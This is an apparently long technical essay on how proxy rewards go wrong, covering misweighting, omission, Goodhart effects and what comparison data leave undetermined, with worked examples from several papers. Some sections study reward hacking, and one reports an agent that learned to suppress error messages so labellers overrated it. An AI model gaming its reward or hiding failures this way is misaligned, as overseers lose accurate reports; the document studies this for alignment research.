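With a perfect measure, the surplus would be half the sum of dᵢ². An imperfect measure preserves a fraction cos² of that, where the cosine is of the angle between the measure's weights and the tasks' true values. This assumes that the worker doesn't mind risk; if the worker does, noise in the measure lowers the surplus further. When all four tasks matter equally, a measure with weights (2, 2, 1, 1) preserves 90% of the surplus, and one that weights two tasks equally and ignores the other two preserves 50%.

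These shares assume that the employer chooses the best strength of incentive, which is lower when the angle is wider. Suppose the employer instead believes the measure is perfect, and sets an incentive that draws out as much total effort as a perfect measure would. The surviving share is then 2cos θ − 1, where θ is the angle, by a little algebra that is not in Budde's paper. At 45° the share is 41% instead of 50%. At 60° it is zero, although a weaker incentive would have preserved a quarter, and beyond 60° the employer would do better to offer no incentive at all. In this model, strong optimisation of a proxy is harmful when its strength is out of proportion to the proxy's accuracy.

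The cos² rule also assumes that effort on one task doesn't make the others easier or harder. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks has value but the performance measure counts both equally. The angle is 45°, so the rule predicts that half the surplus will survive. If effort on either task makes the other easier, the share in Budde's example is three-quarters. If the interaction is equally strong but makes the other task harder, the share is a quarter. The same error in the weights can therefore lose 25%, 50% or 75% of the surplus, depending on how the tasks interact. When attributes of a text support one another, as accuracy and coherence sometimes do, a proxy with poor weights may do better than the angle suggests.

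### When further optimisation starts to hurt

In the economic model, the agent reaches its optimum in a single step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses an angle to explain what happens to the true reward on the way to the optimum. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is then the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The frequencies that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, such as a cube. In Armstrong's account, flat faces make small errors dangerous.

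An optimiser that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest follows a straight line inside the polytope. The true reward rises along this line as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors is less than 90°. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face and has to slide along it in a different direction, and the true reward may start to fall.

In an invented example, a writing assistant's true reward rises and then falls as the optimiser increases the proxy reward. Let the proxy reward be 2 × accuracy + length, with length in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be 3 × accuracy − length. The two weight vectors are 45° apart. Both accuracy and length start at zero, and accuracy is capped at 10 and length at 20. At first, the optimiser adds two points of accuracy for every hundred words. When accuracy reaches 10, the draft is 500 words long and both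 rewards are 25. After that only length can grow, and at 2,000 words the proxy reward is 40 and the true reward has dropped to 10. This happens even though accuracy and length never compete for a resource. The proxy gives length the wrong sign throughout, but gains in accuracy outweigh the harm from added length until accuracy reaches its cap.

This picture gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. If the path has turned by an angle φ away from the proxy's arrow, the true reward can be falling only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ by dividing the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance by the length of the proxy's arrow. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an optimiser that stops when cos φ falls below sin θ never reduces the true reward, provided that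 the actual angle between the proxy and the true reward is no larger than θ. In the writing example, θ is 45°, so sin θ is 0.71. Cos φ is 1 on the first part of the path and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the optimiser at 500 words, where the true reward peaks.

The rule is pessimistic because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. Suppose the readers actually valued a point of accuracy and an extra hundred words equally. That reward is only 18° from the proxy, and it would have risen from 15 to 30 if the optimiser had continued. A developer who knew only that the angle was at most 45° would have stopped at 15, giving up half of the 30.

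Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They blended random pairs of reward functions to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

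We can infer little from the 19.3% figure about how often real training goes wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* called random choice of reward functions an extremely dubious assumption, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The blending partly addresses this objection, since it also produces proxies close to the true reward. But a learned reward differs from the true one in systematic ways that neither random draws nor blends reproduce. The explanation of why drops occur doesn't depend on how the reward functions were sampled.

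### Almost every error can be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how anyone optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms: the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

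If the owner cares about all three rooms equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable, because it never scores cleaning one room above cleaning two. Similarly, a proxy that includes every room but weights them wrongly may or may not be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each a weight of 1 is not hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

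These safe cases exist only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and they disappear if it can act at random. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, earns an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the possible policies include all random ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

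The reason is again geometric. Expected reward is a weighted sum of frequencies, so each reward function has a single arrow. If two arrows point in different directions, some direction has a positive component along one and a negative component along the other. From any policy with room to move in every direction, a small step that way raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because there is still room to move.

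By this standard omission and misweighting are equally unsafe, and so is a weight of 1.0001 where 1 would be correct. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every pair of policies, but it doesn't measure how much harm a given error does. In the recommender world the proxy (2, 2, 1, 1) is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it still delivers 95% of what is possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition also counts policies that an optimiser would be very unlikely to find. In their example, a dish-washing robot's proxy would not reward solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot won't do that while learning to wash dishes.

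### A small reward for a means to an end

A small error can still ruin the outcome entirely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with a three-state world. In the common state, the agent earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it has probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay put or move on to the terminal state, which gives M points and leads back to the common state. People want the terminal state, and the instrumental state matters only as the way to reach it.

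Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points. That is 0.97 points per step, the best any policy can do. The worst average is −1, which the agent gets by entering the instrumental state and never leaving.

Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal state. A full round earns 105 proxy points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there indefinitely, and its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible.

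Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state has this effect, while any reward below 0.99 leaves the agent's behaviour perfect. The proxy can therefore be wrong by almost 2 points without harm, but a slightly larger error takes the true reward from its maximum to its minimum. A developer who increased the bonus gradually would get no warning before the drop. The threshold depends on how rarely the agent can reach the terminal state. If leaving the common state took fewer than 19 steps on average, a bonus of a twentieth of M would do no damage.

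The angle between the true and proxy rewards doesn't reveal the problem either. A policy in this world can be described by how it divides its time among the three states, and on the triangle of all such divisions the two rewards point only about 3° apart. The cos² rule would therefore predict a loss of 0.3%. The rule fails because no policy can spend even 1% of its time in the terminal state, which restricts the achievable divisions to an almost flat sliver of the triangle. Both rewards point in directions nearly perpendicular to the sliver's length, so a 3° turn is enough to move the optimum from one corner to another.

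Marklund and colleagues also show how reward learning could produce this kind of error. People who compare two short recordings often judge them by where they seem to lead. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health. The usual fitting procedure, however, treats each choice as a judgement of what the recording contains. Marklund and colleagues define a state's value as the true expected reward from that state onwards, relative to the average. They prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the state where each step ends, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward for each state equals its value, apart from a constant. In the example, the three states would get learned rewards of 0, 97 and 99. The instrumental state would look nearly as good as the terminal one, and collecting more comparisons would not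 correct the error.

Their other theorem covers milder confusion, in which the proxy is a blend of reward and value. The agent ends up stuck for any fixed share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a share of 5%, the proof covers every M above 3,600 with ε below about 0.017.

The result about learned rewards applies beyond this example, but the proofs of severe loss cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too narrow for realistic settings. They describe a world as vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to revisit, while states that merely lead to them are easy to revisit and have below-average reward. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A learned reward would probably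 credit each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the highest-scoring therapist might keep asking for short periods forever. A provider would notice and fix this, but the fixed system might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal. More recently, Knox and colleagues noted that the optimal policy also stays the same if the learned reward is an action's advantage, meaning how it compares with the best action available in the same state. But in their experiments, agents trained on an approximation of the advantage did badly in some environments.

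### How wrong the trade-off rates can be

A sevenfold error in the weights is tolerable in the recommender world, while an error of 3° is disastrous in the three-state world. These results can be reconciled by measuring error in trade-off rates, the rates at which one attribute exchanges for another. Suppose the true reward is a sum of contributions, one from each attribute, and is zero when every attribute is at its lower bound. If the proxy's trade-off rates are within a factor of k of the true rates everywhere the optimiser can reach, the optimiser always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible true reward.

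The proof, which none of these papers contains in this form, compares the state that the optimiser chooses with the best state.

1. Moving from the chosen state to the best one would lower some attributes, at a cost of A points of true reward, and raise others, for a gain of B points.
2. If B were more than k times A, even a proxy that was wrong by a factor of k would count the move as an improvement, and the optimiser would have made it. So B is at most k × A.
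3. The cost A can't be more than the whole true reward of the chosen state, because that is all there is to lose.
4. The best state is worth the chosen state's reward minus A plus B. That is at most k times the chosen state's reward.

A proxy whose rates are never off by more than a factor of two therefore preserves at least half of the achievable value, whatever resources the attributes compete for and however hard anyone optimises. This bound is often much too low. With weights of (2, 2, 1, 1), it guarantees only 10 points in the recommender world, but the robot achieves 18.97. The bound is also relative to the best state, not the starting state, so it guarantees the recommender's initial 16 points out of 20 only if k is at most 1.25, although the curved frontier in that world allows k to be as high as 7.

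Each of the severe failures breaks the condition. An omitted attribute has a proxy trade-off rate of zero, which no finite k can cover. In the three-state world, spending time in the instrumental state instead of the common one lowers the true reward but raises the proxy reward. The true and proxy rates therefore have opposite signs, and the error is small only when measured as an angle. The linear proxy 1.01x + y is off by 1% where x and y are equal, but the error grows as y gets scarcer because people value each unit of it more. With 99.99 units of x and 0.01 of y, a unit of y is worth 100 times as much to people as a unit of x, while the proxy still values it slightly less than a unit of x.

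Limiting which policies the optimiser can reach may restore the guarantee. If the split between x and y could not go beyond 80 to 20, the linear proxy would be off by a factor of at most 2.02, and the true reward would be 13.42 instead of 10. A KL penalty may have a similar effect if policies with extreme trade-offs are also far from the starting model, which is likely for some attributes and not for others.

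Breaking the condition makes severe loss possible but not certain. The proxy with 5% of its weight on flattery breaks it, because people's own rate for flattery is zero, but wastes only 5% of the budget. Omission also did limited damage in the recommender world. When every attribute is present, Russell's argument holds only if the optimiser can reach a region where the proxy's trade-off rates are wrong by a large factor or have the wrong sign, and there are trades that lead there. A developer who checks the rates only on ordinary drafts could miss such a region, because those drafts measure k only where x and y are nearly equal.

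## What comparison data leave open

A proxy reward is safe if its trade-off rates are roughly right everywhere the optimiser can reach. Comparisons are evidence about those rates only where labellers saw the attributes vary. Elsewhere the rates must come from another source, which determines whether the result resembles omission or misweighting.

### How fitting sets a weight without evidence

An attribute that is equal in every pair drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so the data don't affect its weight. The same is true of many combinations of attributes. If the reward is a weighted sum, each comparison is evidence about only one number, the weighted sum of the differences between two drafts. In a model with 4,096 features, a thousand comparisons therefore leave at least 3,096 independent combinations of weights undetermined. A larger dataset may provide some evidence about all of them,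 but very little about some.

Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as a small constant times the sum of their squares, so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data. If an attribute never differed within a pair, the data give no reason for a nonzero weight, so the penalty makes the fitted weight exactly zero, whatever the true weight is. The reward model then omits the attribute, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes. For example, labellers may care a great deal about accuracy, and the network may represent it, but if the two drafts in every pair were equally accurate, the reward model gives it no weight. If accuracy also competes with something the reward model does score, optimisation pushes accuracy to its minimum.

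The same penalty instead spreads weight across attributes that always move together. Suppose readers value only accuracy, so the true weights on accuracy and a confident tone are (1, 0). In the data, however, a draft that is one point more accurate is always one point more confident too. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the predictions, and the data fix that sum at about 1. The sum of squares is 1 for weights of (1, 0) but only ½ for (½, ½), so the fitted weights are roughly (½, ½), with half of accuracy's weight moved to a spurious feature.

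How much harm this does depends on the available trade-offs. If the squares of accuracy and confidence can add up to at most 100, the policy produces 7.07 of each, and readers get 7.07 points instead of 10. If the two attributes draw on a fixed amount of effort and confidence takes even slightly less effort per point, the policy puts all its effort into confidence. Accuracy then falls to its minimum, just as if the reward function had omitted it.

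The split between accuracy and confidence also depends on their units. If confidence varies by two units whenever accuracy varies by one, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are 0.2 for accuracy and 0.4 for confidence, and confidence accounts for 80% of every difference in score. Penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights instead would give 0 for accuracy and 0.5 for confidence, which omits accuracy. Inside a network, the scale of each feature is largely a result of earlier training, so the features that vary most there probably account for most of the difference in score.

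Without a penalty, a weight that the data don't affect keeps its starting value, which in a new final layer is typically a small random number. The rest of the network comes from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and its associations persist unless the comparisons contradict them. Researchers have measured some of the biases that reward models inherit this way. Fitting can also change scores by accident, because features share the network's inner layers. An adjustment that improves the scores of clear drafts may alter the scores of texts unlike any in the data.

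### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which of these gaps would remain with infinite data. In their setting, an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each move. Labellers compare recordings of the agent and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If labellers can compare recordings of any length, starting from any state, their choices determine the reward of every possible move.

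If people compare only complete recordings of the agent from the usual starting points, their comparisons leave two parts of the reward function undetermined. One is a harmless bonus for progress of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, such as 5 points for entering a room and a penalty of about 5 for leaving it. The other is the reward for any move the agent can't reach from those starting points, which can have any value.

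The result relies on the labellers' mistakes, because how often they choose the worse recording shows how far apart the two scores are. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only the order of the scores, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, error-free labellers would make the same choices among three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 as among three worth 0, 9 and 10. But a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. Real mistakes don't follow the formula exactly, so real comparisons probably identify the order of outcomes more reliably than the distances between them.

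An arbitrary reward for an unreachable move does no harm until the developer uses the reward model in another environment, for instance on a real robot after training in simulation. If very different states are reachable there, the rewards the model assigns to them depend mostly on the learning algorithm's settings, such as its regularization penalty and starting values.

For rewards learned from demonstrations, a much smaller change can be enough. A demonstration shows only an action's average value over its possible consequences. Suppose an action has two equally likely consequences, each truly worth 0. A learned reward of +10 for one and −10 for the other fits equally well, because the average is still 0. If the first consequence has a probability of 90% in the new environment, the action's learned value there is 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences have different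 probabilities in the two environments, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the first environment perfectly and gives the action that value in the second. Comparisons of recordings avoid this particular problem, since labellers can see which consequence occurred.

These results favour using varied data, because two sources with different gaps leave less open together than either does alone. However, most of the sources in the paper have similar gaps within a single environment, so the paper suggests collecting data from several environments. For a writing assistant, that could mean showing labellers some deliberately inaccurate drafts, including some that sound confident.

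### Rare comparisons and small average errors

In a finite dataset, an attribute may vary in only a few pairs, enough for the reward function to learn a weight for it but not the correct one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) includes a proof that uses four options built from two attributes. Suppose the options are drafts and the attributes are an invented quotation, with a true weight of −1, and a lively opening, with a true weight of 0.1. The best draft has the lively opening and no invented quotation.

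Hundreds of comparisons pair a draft that has both attributes with one that has only the invented quotation. Only one comparison pairs a draft that has just the quotation with one that has neither attribute, and the labeller has a 27% chance of choosing the draft with the quotation. If that happens, the best-fitting weight on invented quotations is positive, and the policy may choose a draft that contains one, which lowers the true reward by at least a point. More comparisons of the first kind don't correct this weight, because both drafts contain the quotation. Even with more than 500 of them, the average loss is above 0.1. A test on new comparisons in the same proportions would hardly detect the error.

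In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model's low average error guarantees low regret, the gap between the best possible true reward and what the policy achieves. If the data give every action in every situation a positive probability, a low enough average error guarantees regret as low as the developer wants. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to lead to a very bad policy.

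A simplified case, in which the policy picks one response from a fixed list, shows where the guarantee comes from.

1. Let ε be the average error of the learned scores, and let every response have a probability of at least d in the data.
2. The errors on any two responses can then add up to at most ε/d, since each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least d.
3. The optimiser picks a response over the best one only if its learned score is at least as high. Its true score can therefore be lower by at most the two errors combined, so regret is at most ε/d.

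With 1,000 equally common responses and an average error of 0.0001, regret is at most 0.1. The bound is useless for text because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of twenty words, which makes d practically zero.

The same arithmetic shows how a large error can stay hidden. If a response makes up one in 100,000 of the data and its score is 10 points too high, it adds only 0.0001 to the average error. A KL penalty may not prevent the policy from exploiting this error. Suppose the starting model also produces this response once in 100,000 times, and all other responses have equal scores. At penalty strength β = 1, the optimal policy produces it 18% of the time. At β = 0.5, it produces almost nothing else. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain in general with this type of penalty.

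The negative result shows that such a reward model can exist, but not that fitting would produce it. Whether fitting would do so depends on how penalties and earlier training set the scores of rare responses. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate how often reward models fail, but it does mean that a low test error is weak evidence about how well a model scores responses that are rare in the test data.

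### Attributes that labellers cannot see

An attribute can also vary in many pairs without labellers noticing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models labellers who see only part of what happened and judge each recording by what they think probably happened. In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Labellers see only a log, which shows any error from the CUDA installation unless the agent adds a command that suppresses error messages.

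Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1 point. If the agent also installs CUDA, the total is 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent suppressed the error, because people mind the concealment. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous, since the agent may have stopped there (1 point) or concealed a failure (−5). Labellers who consider these equally likely value such a log at −2. If half of all CUDA installations succeed, trying to install CUDA is worth 3.5 points on average when the agent reports errors and 3 when it suppresses them, but these labellers would value the logs from the second policy at 4.5 on average.

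| Policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The best policy logs errors, but the learned reward favours suppressing them, and in an experiment with these settings the trained agent did so. Concealing a failed installation lowers the true reward by 1 but raises the learned reward by 2, because it also hides the failure. Even with unlimited comparisons, concealment, which labellers can't see, gets a weight with the wrong sign rather than the weight of zero it would have if it were omitted.

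More suspicious labellers would remove this incentive. If they thought there was more than a 5/6 chance that a silent log concealed a failure, the agent would do best to log errors. But suspicion can also make the learned reward favour a worse policy. Suppose only 10% of installations succeed and labellers put the probability of concealment at 90%. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point, but labellers value the silent log at −4.4. The learned reward then favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, with an average true reward of −2.5.

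Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises its learned reward while making labellers overrate it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up true reward to stop labellers from underrating it. They prove that, if what labellers see is a fixed function of what happened, choosing a worse policy over the best one always involves at least one of these failures. The proof leaves out cases where the learned reward ranks the two policies equally.

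A learner that knows what labellers believe can correct for some of this. In experiments with four settings, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the labellers' beliefs found it in three. The second method failed in the setting shown in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. Comparisons there determine only the average reward across the two cases. If labellers consider both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits their choices, but so does a reward of 20 with suppression and 0 without it. Even a perfect model of the labellers' beliefs therefore can't determine the weight on suppressing errors.

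*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) restates the problem in terms of weights. In its model, labellers add up the attributes they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. In an early experiment, people approved of a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that modelled this belief could attribute the approval to grasping instead of the hand's position.

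Lang and Forré prove that the true reward can be fully recovered if the attributes of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the attributes that labellers believed they saw in various recordings. The beliefs can be wrong, as long as they vary enough and are available to the learner. But if an attribute matters and labellers never believe it is present, its weight can remain undetermined. The difficult part is finding out what labellers believe. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models for this, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

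### Acting cautiously on an unset weight

An AI system can keep track of all the plausible values for an unset weight instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that a person writes. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, and she doesn't think of it. The robot later encounters lava. If it takes her reward literally, it will drive through the lava whenever that route is shorter.

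Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants.

1. Assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values on the training maps. The probability of a written reward is proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour it produces), where β here stands for her skill as a designer.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, her reward works equally well whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, so the weight on lava stays as uncertain as it was before.
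3. Draw a sample of likely true rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them.

Without the third step, the uncertainty doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, and crossing one square of lava saves 3 points of travel. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward drives through the lava, just as it would if Alice had left lava out of the reward function. A robot that plans for the worst case values the crossing at −7 and goes around.

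Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. If comparison data don't show whether readers like or dislike length, the worst case is that readers dislike it, and a writing assistant would write as little as possible. If the assistant instead measures length as the distance from a normal 300 words, any departure could be bad, so it would stay at 300. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training map. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

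Caution preserves attributes with unknown weights at their starting levels, even when those levels are poor. The recommender from the earlier sections illustrates this, though the calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the system knows that revenue and engagement each have a weight of 1, but only that the weights on diversity and well-being lie between −2 and 2. If it starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and uses those values as its reference point, the worst-case loss from changing diversity or well-being outweighs any gain from doing so. It therefore leaves both at 6 and reaches 19.5, the same as a robot that has to keep them unchanged, compared with 14.1 under omission. If it starts at (2, 2, 1, 1) instead, it leaves diversity and well-being at 1 and ends at 16.

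In the experiments, robots crossed small grid maps on which 5% of the test squares were lava. Inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also handled correlated attributes, as in a version where two sensors always agreed during training, but on lava one read "target" and the other "grass". A robot that took its reward function literally might head for the lava, while one using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

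A harder version had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values differed by terrain. The method still worked about as well if Alice's reward was a linear function of those measurements. All methods did worse if her reward used a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as a target. After that mistake, the reward contained no sign that the square was unusual.

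A robot using this method avoids anything unfamiliar, including good surprises such as a pot of gold. The inference has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is slow in complex environments. The method also assumes that rewards are linear and that something close to the true reward is among the candidates. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants.

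The same kind of caution works for comparisons. The pessimistic method in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* ranks policies by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. In the example with the invented quotation, many comparisons bear on lively openings and only one on quotations, so the method lowers its reward estimate for any draft that contains a quotation. With enough data, the method's loss approaches zero.

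Nearly every new response from a language model is unusual in some way, so a model trained to avoid everything unfamiliar would hardly change from its starting point. The KL penalty is a rough form of this caution that discourages departures from the starting model. But it discourages changes in well-understood attributes as much as changes in attributes whose weights are unknown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the system will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. A single question about lava would settle Alice's case, but the system has to know to ask about lava. Fitting several reward models to the same data and seeing where they disagree can reveal such questions. This works if the weights the data don't set come from different random starting values. If every model has the same penalty, they all set those weights to zero, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

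## Experiments in simulated worlds where the true reward is known

In a simulated world, the experimenter writes the true reward, trains a policy on a faulty proxy, and then measures how well the policy does by the true reward. Nobody can measure this exactly for a real product. In a simulation, researchers can therefore introduce one known error at a time and measure the damage.

### Nine hand-written proxies

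Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulators. In a traffic simulator, the policy drives a few of the cars on a highway, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In a COVID simulator, the policy raises or lowers restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The others are the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who needs insulin. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of increasing size, with the largest at least a hundred times as big as the smallest. Larger networks can usually reach a higher proxy reward, so they used size as a measure of optimisation pressure. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

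| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Pan and colleagues' type | Effect on the weights | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | Wrong size | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Wrong size | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | Wrong size | No |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | Wrong size | No |
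| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Wrong shape | Yes |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Omission | Yes |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk but ignores treatment cost | Ontological | Omission | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | Wrong sign | No |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Omission | Yes |

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, ontological errors in three of four, and restricted scope in the only case tested. Two of the harmful ontological errors, ignoring political cost and ignoring treatment cost, are omissions of the kind Russell described. The scope error is arguably a third, because it gives no weight to speed away from the merge. If it is included, all three omissions lowered the true reward.

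The omitted attributes got worse, but not always to an extreme. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at about $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. The proxy still limited insulin use, because it penalizes health risk, including the risk from an overdose. In the COVID simulator, the larger network tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but acting this early could provoke public unrest.

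When the proxy replaced commute time with average speed, small networks let their car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The cars already on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

A made-up example shows what went wrong. Suppose 20 cars each travel a kilometre. If all of them drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20 and each trip takes 50 seconds. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 22 metres per second, the average speed rises to 20.9 and those 19 trips take about 45 seconds. But once the stopped car's trip has lasted more than 136 seconds, the average commute is longer than 50 seconds. Speed can't fall below zero, so the proxy's penalty for a stopped car is the same at each moment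 however long the car has waited, while its commute time keeps growing.

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. Tests on smaller networks would not have predicted the drop, just as gradually increasing the bonus gave no warning in the three-state world.

### How much the nine cases show

The contrast between the types is weak evidence, partly because Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies by hand. It could also be due to chance. If type made no difference and four of the eight misweighting and ontological proxies failed, at least three of those four would be ontological 24% of the time.

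The errors also differ in size, since these misweightings reduce a weight only part of the way to zero. In the recommender world, the harm from misweighting approached that of omission as the error grew. An experiment that compares complete omissions with moderate misweightings will probably find omission worse, even if the two errors differ only in degree.

The misweighted Riverraid proxy did no harm when Pan and colleagues increased optimisation pressure by using larger networks. But when they instead trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. At least two of the four misweightings can therefore do harm.

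Pan and colleagues also used some of their policies to test methods for detecting bad behaviour. One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of other policies. Of the 22 labelled policies trained on two misweighted traffic proxies, 16 were problematic, as were 6 of the 13 trained on the COVID proxy that omitted political cost. The labels aren't on a common scale across simulators, so these shares can't show whether omission or misweighting is worse, but they don't support the idea that misweighting is mild.

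A simple case in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how much misweighting alone can lower the true reward. Two reward channels score a policy's actions, and the true reward gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The proxy includes both channels, but the training rules treat them alike. The true reward rises at first as the policy chooses the better action more often, then falls towards 0.19 as the policy settles on the action that does well on the easier channel, compared with 0.83 for the better action.

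### Good proxies that fail under pressure

The harmful proxies in these simulators were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues found that most had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even for fully trained policies. The only exception was the proxy that used speed in place of commute time.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy partly by such a correlation, which must hold in the situations that some ordinary policy, such as a model of human driving, encounters. When people drive normally, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. In traffic, COVID and diabetes simulators, they found a correlation under ordinary behaviour that broke down when they optimised the proxy, leaving the true reward lower than under the ordinary policy. They also report that in realistic cases a proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large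 amounts in some states. A designer who checks a proxy against ordinary behaviour is unlikely to notice those states, because ordinary behaviour rarely leads there.

Their remedy is to penalize a policy for visiting different situations from the ordinary policy. The usual KL penalty measures only differences in the actions chosen, and a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. Penalizing unusual situations gave a higher true reward in all of their environments. This supports the earlier point that limiting what the optimizer can reach protects against weights that are wrong only in remote regions.

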